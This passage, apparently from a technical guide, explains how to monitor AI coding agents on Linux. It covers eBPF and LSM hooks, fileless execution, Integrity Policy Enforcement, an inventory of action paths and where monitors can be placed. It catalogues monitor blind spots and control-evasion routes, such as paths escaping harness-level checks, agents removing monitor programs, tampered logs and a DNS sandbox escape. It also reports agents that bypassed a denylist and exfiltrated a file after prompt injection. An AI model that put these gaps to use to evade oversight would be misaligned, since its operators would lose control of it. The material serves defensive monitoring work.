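The LSM hook for loading is also a good place to record loads, because the kernel calls it for both signed and unsigned programs. A useful record contains the time, the process that requested the load, the type of program and the result of the signature check. The monitor should send each record to another machine immediately, because an intruder whose program is already in the kernel may be able to tamper with records stored locally.

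An operator can also compare the programs loaded in the kernel with a list of expected programs. The kernel can report details of every loaded program, map and attachment. *Signed BPF programs*, the cover letter for the original signing patches, describes adding hashes (short digital fingerprints) for one common type of map and says developers could easily extend this to programs. Names alone are weak evidence, since a program's author chooses its name.

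The comparison has to catch missing programs as well as extra ones. Suppose a server should have 12 eBPF programs, eight for networking and four for the monitor. If the kernel reports 13, someone needs to explain the extra one. If it reports 11 and the missing program belongs to the monitor, the server may have a new blind spot, either because somebody removed the program or because a kernel upgrade stopped it from loading. Even if the total is 12, the operator has to check that they are the expected programs. An hourly comparison will miss a program that was loaded and removed between checks, so the operator also needs the record of loads.

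### Protecting the monitor's own programs

*Agent-Warden* is built on eBPF, and its threat model explicitly trusts the kernel, the verifier and runtime, and the privileged component that loads its programs. *Agent-Warden* adds that eBPF's checks are not an absolute security boundary. An agent that can control the loading component doesn't need to defeat the monitor's programs, because it can have them removed.

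The component should therefore run under a separate account, outside the agent's container, and should load and attach everything before the harness starts the agent. Otherwise the agent can act unmonitored for a short period at startup.

Maps also need protection. A monitor may use one to store its settings, such as which processes to watch, and a process that can write to this map could change the monitor's behaviour without modifying its programs. The kernel lets a monitor freeze a map after filling it, and it can tie a map to one program. Both measures suit only settings that don't change while the monitor runs. If a map has to be updated as new processes start, the operator has to control which processes can open it.

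### Why there may be no file to examine

When a tool call runs a command, the kernel normally loads the program from a file on disk. A monitor can record the file's path, and a scanner can examine the file before or after it runs. With fileless execution, the code may exist only in memory, where a disk scanner can't find it.

Code that runs without a file on disk can be in a memory file, which behaves like a regular file but is kept in memory, or in ordinary memory that a program has marked as executable. It can also be text that a program passes directly to an interpreter such as Python. Coding agents do this routinely, because a few lines of Python are often the quickest way to answer a question about some data.

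*Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, includes a sample log entry from a security module that refused a program's request for executable memory. The entry identifies the process, the LSM hook and the rule that applied, but it shows question marks for the file's path, device and inode number. The monitor detected and blocked the request but can't identify the code. The problem is worse for scripts, because an interpreter normally reads them as plain text, and the kernel doesn't treat reading text as execution.

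Fileless execution is often legitimate. For instance, runc, a widely used program for starting containers, copies a program into a sealed memory file before running it. Many language runtimes also produce machine code in memory to make programs faster. Alerting on every case would produce many false alarms on a machine that runs containers.

### Identity by path, content and origin

Monitors and security policies identify programs in three main ways, and each leaves something out.

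| Identity | What the monitor compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Path | The file's name and location | The same program in another location; changed content in the same location; code with no path |
| Content | A hash of the file | The significance of a hash that isn't on its list; code that was never in a file |
| Origin | Where the file came from, such as a protected disk or a trusted signer | Harmful use of a trusted program; malicious code from an authorized developer; code produced in memory |

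Paths are easy to read and usually stay the same when a program is updated, but they identify a location rather than a program. Ona (2026), which sells a control that uses hashes instead of paths, reported in March that a coding agent bypassed a command denylist while trying to finish a task. Nobody had told the agent to evade anything, so relying on such a list is risky even when an agent has no hostile instructions.

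A hash identifies a program wherever its file is stored, but every update changes the hash. A denylist allows any program with an unfamiliar hash, including a new version of one it was meant to block. An allowlist blocks such programs until somebody approves them, which is safer but requires constant maintenance, and a coding agent that compiles its own programs will keep producing new hashes.

Identifying programs by origin takes less maintenance because one rule can cover every file on a protected disk. But none of these identifiers helps much with an interpreter, because Python has the same path, hash and origin whether it is adding numbers or deleting a database.

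### Limits on executable memory files

When Linux introduced memory files, it made them all executable, and programs could not request a non-executable one. In *Introduction of non-executable mfd*, Verkamp and Xu explain why this was a problem for ChromeOS, where all programs are supposed to come from a disk that the system verifies at startup. An attacker could overwrite a memory file that a program had created only to share data, and then run it.

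Programs can now create memory files that can never become executable, and the setting vm.memfd_noexec controls how the kernel treats memory files created without this option. With 0, they are executable, as before. With 1, they aren't, unless the program explicitly requests an executable file, which newer software can do. With 2, the kernel refuses to create them. Only 2 bans executable memory files, but it also blocks older software that uses memory files harmlessly and doesn't know about the option.

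The setting can differ between containers, and the kernel applies to each one the strictest value set for it or any container above it. An operator could therefore set 2 for the agent's container and leave the host at 0, where runc may need executable memory files. It is worth testing the agent's usual tools before relying on this. The setting doesn't affect executable memory outside memory files.

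### Deciding by origin with Integrity Policy Enforcement

Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) is a security module that decides what may run according to a file's origin and integrity. Linux 6.12 introduced it, as Phoronix reports in *Linux 6.12 Landing Integrity Policy Enforcement "IPE" Module*. A policy might allow programs only from a disk whose contents the kernel checks against a known hash. IPE applies the policy when a program starts, loads a library or makes memory executable, so it also covers cases where code runs without going through a normal program start.

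IPE can't verify code that a program generates in memory, because that code has no origin to check. A strict policy can block all of it, as in the sample log, but this also stops language runtimes that depend on generated code. The Linux kernel documentation recommends IPE for devices with a fixed purpose, such as a network firewall, and describes it as far from suitable for general-purpose computers. Publishers usually sign software packages but not the individual files inside them, so IPE often has nothing to check after installation. IPE may suit an agent with a fixed set of tools on a read-only disk, but it would constantly block a coding agent that installs packages and compiles programs.

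IPE normally logs only violations of its policy. With ipe.success_audit=1, it also logs the programs it allows, which is noisy but gives the monitor a much fuller history. In permissive mode, IPE logs violations without blocking them, so an operator can find out what a policy would break before enforcing it.

An IPE policy must include a default for every operation that IPE knows, and newer kernels may add operations. The documentation suggests that owners who want old policies to keep working after an upgrade set a general default of "allow", with stricter defaults for particular operations. A new operation is then allowed until somebody writes a rule for it, which is the problem that Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults were meant to prevent.

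### Asking before a script runs

Until a recent change, IPE could evaluate an interpreter but not the scripts it ran, as the kernel developer Yanzhu Huang explains in *ipe*, a patch series from November 2025. The change builds on a check that Linux 6.14 introduced and that Torvalds merged in January 2025, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*. An interpreter uses the flag AT_EXECVE_CHECK to check whether the kernel would allow a file to run. The kernel applies its security rules and returns the result without running the file. Wu (2025) submitted IPE's support for the check in December 2025, in *IPE update for 6.19*, and IPE's documentation now includes it.

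Two settings on a process determine what the interpreter should do with the answer. *Executability check*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes them in detail:

- SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE tells the interpreter to refuse script files that fail the check.
- SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE tells it to refuse commands that someone types or supplies directly as text. It may still accept commands from an open file that passes the check.

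An administrator can use either setting alone or both together. Restricting files but allowing typed commands suits a person's working session, while using both suits a service that should run only trusted scripts. Each setting has a lock, which the documentation recommends using except in test environments. Using both settings would block much of a coding agent's normal work, since it writes new scripts and supplies short pieces of code as text. Using both is a better fit for an agent that runs only scripts its operator has already approved.

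Even with both settings off, the interpreter should still make the check and ignore the result. This gives administrators a record of what the interpreter was about to run, so they can see which scripts a stricter policy would stop.

The kernel applies IPE to compiled programs by itself, but it can apply IPE to scripts only if the interpreter requests a check and enforces the result. Developers have to add this support to existing interpreters, and the Linux kernel documentation for version 7.1 still describes this dependence on the interpreter. The interpreter also has to check every file it treats as code, including libraries, and must not let users turn off the checks through its configuration.

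An operator therefore needs to know which interpreters on the machine make the check, and can test each one with a harmless script that the policy forbids. If an interpreter runs the script anyway, the operator can remove that interpreter from the agent's environment or accept that the kernel won't apply the policy to its scripts. If the interpreter stays, the harness may have the best record, because the tool call contains the text that the model asked to run, though not any further code that the script produces or downloads.

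## Listing the ways an agent can act and measuring which are checked

People eventually noticed the monitoring gaps involving io_uring, eBPF and fileless execution and wrote about them publicly, but an operator can't count on that for every interface an agent might use. The first task is therefore to list the ways a particular agent can act and note whether the monitor observes each one. Later decisions about where to put the monitor and what to switch off depend on this list.

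The most reliable way to make an inventory is to start from effects, such as changing a file, starting a program or sending data to another machine. The operator lists every interface that can produce each effect, then marks the ones the monitor observes. An operator can learn little about what the agent can do from the list of tools already in the harness, so that list is a poor substitute.

### Why the inventory starts from effects

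Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa gave an agent the same repository task under three configurations in *Beyond Guardrails* (2026). The first offered all the tools. The second removed selected tools for running programs, writing files and using the web. The third protected the targets by letting only the administrator read a secret marker file and closing the tested network routes to a local test server. The researchers also attempted each effect directly, without the agent.

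With the tools removed, all nine direct attempts still succeeded: three to read the marker, three to reach the server and three to start a process. The researchers then planted instructions in the repository that told the agent to fetch the marker. It obtained the marker in six of ten runs with all the tools and in six of ten with the smaller set. When the file itself was protected, the agent tried in eight runs but never succeeded. Ten runs per set of tools with a single model are too few to show that removing tools made no difference, since the 95% interval for six out of ten runs from 31% to 83%. The direct attempts are better evidence because they don't depend on what the model chose to do.

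Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, examined the tools of a commercial coding agent. The harness offered 143 tools in one session, but only 43 were visible at the start, and the agent had to run a search to load the other 100. A list of tools copied at the start would have included only 30% of them. But those 43 tools could already produce all ten kinds of effect in Takashita's classification, so a list of effects made at the start would have been complete.

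One of the 43 tools was a shell, which could produce five of the ten effects by itself, so removing the other tools for those five would not have prevented any of them. The remaining five, such as publishing something or contacting a person, needed credentials that the shell didn't have. These figures cover one session and are one interpretation rather than an audit, because the agent itself classified the tools from their descriptions.

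*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on agent security, lists files, processes, networks, repositories, cloud services and stores of persistent memory as things that an agent's tools can affect. An operator can start with this list and add effects specific to the agent, such as sending email or spending money.

Most effects need more than one row because several interfaces can produce them. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* gives an example. Claude Code has built-in tools that read and edit files inside its own process, and a shell that can start other programs to read and edit the same files. A control on one route does not automatically cover the other, so "change a file" needs at least two rows.

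### guardscope's 15 paths

Tracing effects back to interfaces is slow, but guardscope, the measurement framework by Toyoda and colleagues, provides a starting list of 15 paths. Each path is a route from the model's decision to an effect. The researchers worked backwards from the ways real harnesses produce effects and grouped the paths into nine families. The last column of the table counts the paths in each family that escape every monitor above the kernel, meaning in the harness or in a gateway between the harness and its tool servers.

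| Family | What it covers | Paths | Escape every placement above the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-process | Tools that run inside the harness's own process | 2 | 1 |
| Spawned processes | Programs that the harness starts | 2 | 1 |
| Network egress | Outgoing connections other than tool-server calls | 2 | 1 |
| Remote tool-server call | Requests to a tool server over HTTP, the web's protocol | 1 | 0 |
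| Local tool-server call | Requests to a tool server on the same machine | 2 | 0 |
| Nested tool-server call | Requests that one tool makes to a tool server | 1 | 0 |
| Delegation | Work that the agent passes to another agent | 1 | 0 |
| Deferred execution | Work that the agent leaves to a scheduler or other background service | 1 | 1 |
| Non-dispatch channels | Effects and messages that don't begin with a tool call | 3 | 1 |
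| Total | | 15 | 5 |

Paths in the same family can look almost identical from the harness and still need separate rows. For example, the harness can check a program when a tool call starts it, and that check reasonably covers whatever the program does before the call returns. If the program keeps running afterwards, its later operations get no new check. guardscope therefore counts the two cases as different paths, although both begin with the same kind of request.

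### Three outcomes for eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues surveyed the products that people use to control agents and reduced their positions to eight designs, including one with no control at all. For each combination of path and design, they worked out what should happen:

- The design checks an action if its route crosses a point where the control applies its policy.
- The action bypasses the control if its route crosses no such point and nothing else blocks it.
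- The design prevents the action if something outside the policy blocks the route, such as a network filter that refuses all direct connections.

Some combinations are conditional because the result depends on how the operator connects the parts. For instance, when an agent delegates work, the harness can check the second agent's actions only if that agent shares the harness's checks or inherits its settings.

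| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Conditional | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same gateway, with direct outgoing connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same gateway and block, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
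| Permission checks and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding a gateway to the harness's permission checks leaves the counts unchanged, because the gateway provides more detail about requests the harness already checks but covers no new paths. Five paths cross no checkpoint above the kernel, so an operator could install every design in the middle of the table and still miss all five.

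A monitor in the kernel does much better, checking 13 paths unconditionally. It can't check a tool whose whole effect stays in the harness's memory, because such a tool never calls the kernel. A monitor in the harness can check that tool, so in principle the two placements complement each other. Yet when Toyoda and colleagues sorted existing products into the eight designs, gateways formed the largest group.

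All these counts come from reasoning about the designs. To assess an individual product, guardscope has a static stage in which the analyst reads the source code and decides whether the product can check each path. The analyst must cite the file that supports each answer and can answer "uncertain".

### Replaying 15 actions

A product may not check everything its position allows it to check, so guardscope also has a stage that runs the product. This stage uses a fixed set of 15 prepared actions: seven tool calls, two direct network actions, and six others that write files, start programs or read credentials. The framework feeds the same actions to a real harness in every run without using a model, so a difference between two runs can't come from a model choosing another method.

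Each run follows the same order:

1. The framework starts the harness and the control in the chosen design.
2. It sends one action that the control's policy must refuse. The run continues only if the control refuses the action and the refusal appears in its records.
3. The framework begins the measurement and replays the 15 actions.
4. It ends the measurement, collects the control's decision records and compares them with the records of a separate kernel sensor.

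A control can take some time to start working after its container has started, and any actions that arrive in between go through unchecked. Without the test refusal, the experiment would count these actions as bypasses caused by the control's position, when the actual cause was its slow start. An operator can use the same test whenever a monitor that blocks actions restarts.

The sensor is Tracee, a program that records kernel events using eBPF. guardscope treats the control's records only as claims and relies on Tracee to establish what happened. If Tracee records an effect and the control has no matching decision, the action bypassed the control. If the control reports a refusal, guardscope checks that Tracee recorded no trace of the action. When the evidence is inconclusive, guardscope labels the action "indeterminate". It can run without the sensor, but then it marks all results as self-reported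 and unverified.

Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight designs with a harness called Pi. They repeated the simplest gateway design with a second harness, OpenClaw, and got identical counts. Five of the designs also gave the same counts on two kinds of processor. The results therefore seem to depend on the position of the control and not on the particular machine, although they compared only one design across harnesses.

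### What each control checked

For the kernel design, the researchers used ActPlane, which checks every event that reaches one of its configured hooks (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, *ActPlane*, 2026). ActPlane allowed six of the 15 actions and stopped one by killing a program as it started, while the other eight bypassed it. The table compares this run with the design that combines the harness's permission checks and a gateway.

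| Kind of action | Actions | Checked by harness and gateway | Checked by ActPlane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| File writes, program starts and credential access | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Direct network actions | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 7 |

Each design checked seven of the 15 actions, or 47%, but no action was checked by both. ActPlane missed every tool call because none of its hooks covered the channels that carried them. It also missed one of the two network actions, an outgoing message, because it had no hook for it. Adding the two columns gives 14 of 15, which suggests that an operator would benefit from using both designs, though nobody measured them together.

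ActPlane did much worse than the analysis of its position would suggest. The workload used four of the 15 paths, and the derived table shows a kernel placement checking all four, so a control that matched the table would have checked all 15 of the workload's actions. Toyoda and colleagues describe their runs as confirming the derived outcomes, and treat the kernel row as an upper limit that a product reaches only if it has the right hooks. Reading the row this way is fair, but it means the experiment did not confirm that any real product can check 13 paths.

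### Two different fifteens

The two main results, 13 of 15 and seven of 15, can't be compared directly, because the first is out of 15 kinds of route and the second is out of 15 individual actions, all on four of those routes. The denominators are equal only by coincidence, so the results don't show that ActPlane achieved about half of what was possible.

ActPlane checked every action on one of the four paths in the workload, one of two actions on another, and none on the remaining two. It therefore covered 25% of the paths if a path counts only when ActPlane checks every action on it, or 50% if one checked action is enough. Converting any of these figures into another requires knowing how many actions used each path.

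The percentage of actions checked also changes with the workload. If the workload had included 70 tool calls instead of seven, ActPlane would have checked seven of 78 actions, or 9%. Without any tool calls, the same program would have checked seven of eight, or 88%. Because the percentage depends on the workload as well as the control, an operator who wants a useful figure needs a workload that resembles the agent's everyday work.

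People can also change the denominator by deciding which actions count as risky. In an example from *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), a monitor scored one of three tool calls. Counting all three as risky gives coverage of 33%. Counting only the two that changed something gives 0%, because the monitor had scored the harmless one. The narrower definition lowered coverage here, but a vendor could just as easily choose one that raises it.

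Some claims count forms of use rather than paths or actions. For example, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". This is useful to know, but a company could monitor every form of use and still fail to record many of the actions within each one.

Possible coverage and measured coverage have different uses in an inventory. The list of paths shows where a blind spot could be, including on paths the agent has never taken. A measurement shows whether the monitor works on the paths somebody tried, so even a high figure doesn't rule out a blind spot on a path that wasn't in the workload. A high figure for possible coverage can include paths for which the vendor never wrote the hook.

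### Limits of the study

The workload used only four paths, so the results for the other 11, including every conditional result, rest entirely on analysis of the designs. Those 11 include four of the five paths that escape all placements above the kernel, so the experiment directly supports the study's most striking finding for only one path. The reasoning for the other four is straightforward, since a control can't check something that doesn't pass through it, but ActPlane missed eight actions even though the reasoning about the kernel was also straightforward.

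The list of paths may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues developed it in discussion with two AI models, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai and OpenAI's ChatGPT 6.1-Sol. The researchers and each model proposed a list independently, reviewed the other lists and worked towards an agreed version. This is a sensible way to catch one participant's omissions, but it is less likely to catch a path that all of them overlooked. People and models who learn about harnesses from the same public documentation may well overlook the same paths.

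Even a complete list goes out of date when an interface changes. One of guardscope's paths covers requests that a tool server sends back to the harness, for instance to ask the user for a missing detail. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tool servers, changed how this exchange works in July 2026. A server that needs more input now requests it in its reply, and the harness repeats its original call with the answer attached. Some of the older features will keep working for at least another year, so one agent may use both methods with different servers. Each row of an inventory should therefore have a date and the version of the interface it describes.

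A control may check an action and still misjudge it, sometimes because it didn't receive enough information about the action. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) examined this problem in Oathpost, a control that Shaw built. Oathpost can apply one policy from four positions: inside the agent's code, in front of a tool server, on the network, or just before a coding agent calls a tool.

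Shaw tried to send 1,540 test cases through each position. The position before a coding agent's tool calls could not pass on everything the test required in 1,188 cases, or 77%. Shaw's configuration of the test software accounted for 857 of these, but it doesn't explain the other 331, or 21% of all cases. When a position could pass on everything required, it almost always gave the same decision as the position inside the agent's code.

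The exception was a fault in the same coding-agent position, which could not convert certain unusual argument values and so never requested a decision from the policy service. Oathpost's default setting let the call proceed, and the only sign was an increase in a counter of missing evidence. An operator can set Oathpost to refuse calls when it has no decision, which stops the action but still leaves no decision record. An inventory that said only "passes through Oathpost" would have missed this fault, so it helps to also note what information the monitor receives at each interface.

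### An inventory for a coding agent

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent's shell commands run in a container, while the harness runs outside it. The agent can edit a repository and can update an issue tracker through a tool server. The harness logs every tool call, a kernel monitor watches processes in the container, and a network filter limits what can leave the container.

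Vendors' descriptions of what their products don't cover are a good source of rows. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands doesn't restrict its built-in file tools or its tool servers, which run directly on the user's machine. Anthropic also lists helper commands that Claude Code starts with the user's full access. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) explains that Prempti, Falco's extension for coding agents, records the tool calls that an agent declares but not the system calls that result from them. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti records both commands but not what the program does.

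The company's inventory might begin like this:

| Effect | Interface | Harness log | Kernel monitor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a file | Built-in file tool | Path and new content | Nothing, because the tool runs outside the container | Observed |
| Change a file | Program started from the shell | The command | The file and the process | Observed |
| Start a program | Shell | The command | The program and its parent | Observed |
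| Change an issue | Tool server | Tool name and arguments | Nothing | Observed |
| Send data out | Program that opens a connection | The command | Destination and process | Observed |
| Send data out | Program that sends single messages without a connection | The command | Nothing | Prevented by the network filter |
| Start a program outside the container | Helper script that the harness runs after each edit | Nothing | Nothing | Not observed |
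| Run a program later | Job left with a scheduler | The command that submits the job | Unknown | Unknown |

The company should mark an interface as observed only if the record contains the effect it cares about. The harness log has the command in the second row, but a command such as "run the tests" doesn't show which files the tests change. That row counts as observed because the kernel monitor records those changes. The fourth row counts as observed because of the harness log, which is the only record with the content of the change to the issue.

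The helper script is easy to leave out because the model never calls it. But the agent can still influence the script if it reads files the agent has edited. Moving the whole harness into the container would bring the script and the built-in file tools under the kernel monitor. Anthropic recommends the same remedy for processes outside its shell sandbox.

Whether the monitor checks scheduled jobs is unknown, because a job may run later as a child of the scheduler, outside the group of processes that the monitor watches. The company could probably guess the answer from the documentation, but this path is conditional in guardscope's analysis even for a monitor placed in the kernel, so a guess is not good enough.

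A workable rule is to treat every unknown row as a blind spot until a test shows otherwise. If the agent doesn't need the interface, the company should block it. If the agent does need it, somebody should send a harmless action through it and check whether the action was recorded. Until that test is done, the company should run the agent where that interface can do little damage. Each unknown row needs a named owner and a deadline, or it may stay unknown indefinitely.

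The rule is strict because mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, a point made in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on enforcing agents' commitments. Until the company tests the scheduler, it can't say whether the agent has another way to act.

The coverage figure also has to include unknown rows. As far as the company knows, seven of the eight interfaces in the table are open to the agent, and the monitors observe five of those seven, so coverage is 71%. Leaving out the scheduler because nobody has tested it would raise the figure to 83% and give the company a reason not to test interfaces.

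The same rule can apply to interfaces missing from the table. Takashita's software, which checks what programs can reach, reports an error if it finds an exposed function that its map doesn't list. The company could compare the tools, servers and programs available to the agent with its inventory each time the agent starts, and add anything unlisted in a new row marked unknown.

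## Choosing where to place the monitor

After listing the agent's interfaces, an operator can decide where to place a monitor. A monitor near the model can record why the agent acted, while one near the disk or network can record what the action did. No single placement does both well, so several recent systems combine two placements.

### One action in two records

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a spelling mistake in a project's documentation and rebuild the web pages. The agent edits the source file, then runs the project's build program from its shell. The harness and a kernel monitor both record this harmless second step.

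| | Harness record | Kernel record |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The agent's session, on its fourth turn | A build process that a shell started |
| What happened | A request to run the build program | 36 changed files and one connection to a font server |
| Why | The developer asked for new pages | Nothing |

The harness record gives the purpose but omits the connection to another machine. The kernel record includes the connection, but it would look the same if hidden instructions on a web page had told the agent to run the build.

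Older software has the same division, but handles it by enforcing each rule at the layer that has the necessary information. In an example from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the kernel restricts which files a browser can write, while the browser controls which cookies it sends to each website. An agent turns a request in ordinary language almost directly into commands, with no layer in between where such a rule could be enforced.

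### Six placements compared

| Placement | What it records | What it loses | Main cost | Platform changes that threaten it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's transcript | Prompts, the model's text, tool calls and their results | Effects that no tool reported | Storing and reading private text | A harness that shortens old messages; a provider that stops returning the model's reasoning |
| Harness | Tool name, arguments, session and user's request | What a program does once it has started | Upkeep with each new version of the harness | New tools that don't pass through the check |
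| Gateway in front of tools | The content of each request to a tool server | Shell commands, local files and often the user's request | An extra step for every call | A new tool protocol; tools that connect directly |
| System-call hooks | The call, its arguments and the process | Purpose; requests inside queues such as io_uring's | Some slowdown and many irrelevant events | New system calls; interfaces that bundle many operations into one call |
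| LSM hooks | The object, the process and the kind of access | Purpose; most attempts that ordinary permissions refused | Some slowdown; administrator's rights | New kernel routes without a hook |
| Virtual machine boundary | Whatever enters or leaves the machine | Which program inside acted, and why | A separate virtual machine for each agent | New shared devices; hardware that hides the machine's memory from the host |

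The transcript is the easiest source to obtain because the harness already has it, and it is the only one that contains the model's stated reasons. But it is weak evidence of what happened, and someone may be able to alter it. Pirch and colleagues tested whether a person who could only send messages to an agent could tamper with its log files, and the attack worked on three of four open-source agents. Most agents keep their log in an ordinary file that a tool can overwrite, so a transcript used for monitoring should be stored where the agent's tools can't write.

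A check in the harness can use the same information before the action happens. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out requirements for systems that check agents' actions, and compares several places to put the check. Errico rates a check inside the agent's software highest for context because it can read the user's original request, the conversation and the agent's memory. Context matters when an action is acceptable only in some circumstances. For example, a company may let an agent read customer records and send email, but an email to an outside address just after the agent has read those records could be a leak. Errico rates this placement only medium for resistance to bypass, because a tool can run through code that nobody connected to the check.

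A gateway is easier to install because the operator only has to change the address the agent uses for its tool servers. Errico rates its resistance to bypass as high, provided the network forces all tool traffic through it. Even then, it doesn't record shell commands or changes to local files. It also adds a point of failure, because tool calls should stop if the gateway does.

Monitors placed in the kernel cover programs that the harness started but doesn't track. System-call hooks are better if failed attempts matter, such as when ordinary permissions stop a program from opening a password file. LSM hooks miss most of those attempts, but they let a monitor block an action, which tracepoints don't.

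Kernel monitors also depend on the kernel version. When Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, its eBPF programs loaded on Linux 6.17 but failed on the 6.8 and 7.0 kernels they tried. An operator who upgrades or downgrades the kernel may lose the monitor.

### Monitoring from outside a virtual machine

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs under a hypervisor, the software that shares the physical hardware among virtual machines. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), the hypervisor is a good place for a monitor because programs inside the virtual machine can't modify it, and it can inspect the machine's entire state, which is called introspection. Some introspection tools take memory snapshots at intervals and can miss anything that starts and finishes between two snapshots. Others respond to events as they happen.

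Introspection gives the monitor raw memory, from which it has to reconstruct files and processes. This requires information about the specific kernel running in the virtual machine, so a kernel upgrade can break the monitor. Confidential virtual machines are a greater threat to introspection because their hardware stops the hypervisor from reading their memory. *RealmEye* (2026) explains that ordinary introspection then fails. One system for AMD processors avoids this problem by putting the monitor inside the virtual machine, at a higher privilege level than the kernel. *RealmEye* found no existing solution for Arm's confidential virtual machines. A company that adopts confidential machines for privacy should therefore check whether its monitor depends on introspection.

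*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) uses the boundary more simply. Each job runs in a small virtual machine without a network card, and the host controls every way out. A separate signing program decides whether to allow each command from the host, each outgoing connection and each changed file the operator copies back. It signs a record of each decision. In a demonstration, it recorded decisions on seven commands and 39 connections.

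The record leaves out actions that stay inside the boundary. If the host starts a script that runs a hundred commands, the record contains one decision for the script and further entries only for actions that cross the boundary. For most encrypted connections, it includes the destination but not the content. The boundary passed all 13 of Ghosh's tests, but the tests were scripted, and nobody has yet told a capable agent to try to get out. Ghosh also hasn't measured how much the system slows an agent down.

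Closing every way out matters because a boundary can have blind spots too. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI that a research agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The sandbox's network filter didn't cover DNS. In Tracekit Box, the host looks up names, and programs inside the virtual machine can't make DNS requests.

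### Joining purpose and effect

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, joins the two kinds of record without changes to the harness. It reads the agent's messages to the model just before encryption and the replies just after decryption, and records process, file and network events in the kernel. It then uses three clues to match a kernel event to a model response:

- The process is a descendant of the agent.
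- The event happened shortly after the response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, address or command in the response also appears in the event.

A second language model reads the combined record and looks for actions that don't fit the task. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server while building a program. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. This shows that the approach can work, but one attack isn't enough to estimate how often it fails. The matching also breaks if a harness switches to an encryption library that AgentSight doesn't watch, because AgentSight still records the kernel events but loses the messages that explain them.

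The time window also fails when an agent's action has a delayed effect. *Agent-Warden*, from September 2026, handles this by attaching a mark to the agent's process. The mark passes to any file the process writes, and then to any process that reads the file. In the main test, a script started by the agent wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program read it later. Agent-Warden reconstructed this chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two storage methods and two kinds of processor. Langfuse, a tool that traces events inside the application, recorded only the agent's part.

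The developers chose the chain in advance, so the test shows that Agent-Warden works reliably on that chain but doesn't measure how many others it would miss. Agent-Warden doesn't record prompts, so it can link a file to an agent but not to a reason. Its marks disappear when the machine restarts, and sometimes earlier if memory runs short. It also can't record operations made through io_uring, an interface Linux introduced more than seven years ago.

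*AgentLoupe*, from October 2026, combines marks with the model's messages. It gives each new request to the model a separate label, which then spreads through processes, files and network connections. In one test, an agent scheduled a job that later opened a network connection, and AgentLoupe traced the connection to the conversation in which the agent had created the job. AgentSight couldn't have done this, because the system's scheduler started the job, and it ran long after the model's response. In another test, AgentLoupe linked a command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had written to a file.

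Two successful examples are not enough to establish accuracy. Labels can spread too widely, so that unrelated actions appear connected, or fail to spread when they should. *AgentLoupe* acknowledges that nobody has measured how often either happens.

ActPlane (Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) lets an agent use its understanding of a task to write rules that the kernel enforces. Zheng and colleagues studied instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. Of the rules that concerned something observable on the system, only 26% could be applied without more information about the project or task. For example, "Run the tests before committing" doesn't name the test program. With ActPlane, the agent can work out such details and add a precise rule, but it can't weaken rules loaded before it started. ActPlane can block an action that breaks a rule and explain to the agent how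 to comply.

Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with three methods that check tool calls, using 190 recorded sequences of actions. ActPlane detected 77% of the 114 violations, while the other methods detected between 34% and 40%. Most of its advantage came from actions inside programs that a tool call had started. It wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sequences that followed the rules, though each of the other methods did so more often. After the researchers revised the rules that had led to missed violations, ActPlane detected 95%. That figure is probably optimistic, because they tested the revised rules on the same sequences.

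After ActPlane detected a violation, the agent went on to comply in 98% of cases when it received an explanation, but in only 31% when it didn't. ActPlane detected almost as many violations without explanations. Telling the agent why an action was blocked is therefore important for operators who want to block actions, but unnecessary for those who only want a record.

*AgentKernel* proposes connecting the harness and kernel layers before a tool starts. A check in the harness would use the agent's purpose and the source of its instructions to produce a list of permitted operations. eBPF probes would enforce this list on the tool and every program it starts. This is attractive because the kernel wouldn't need to interpret the agent's purpose, but an overly narrow list would block legitimate work.

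All four tested systems are fast enough for ordinary use.

| System | Workload | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Three coding tasks | 0.4% to 4.9%, average 2.9% |
| ActPlane | Replay of an agent's tool calls, with 32 rules | 1.9% |
| ActPlane | Building the Linux kernel | 6.5% with 32 rules, up to 8.4% with 100 |
| Agent-Warden | Bursts of process and file operations | 0.2% to 1.1% on an AMD processor, 3.5% on an Arm processor |
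| AgentLoupe | Three coding tasks | 4.5% to 8.0%, average 6.7% |

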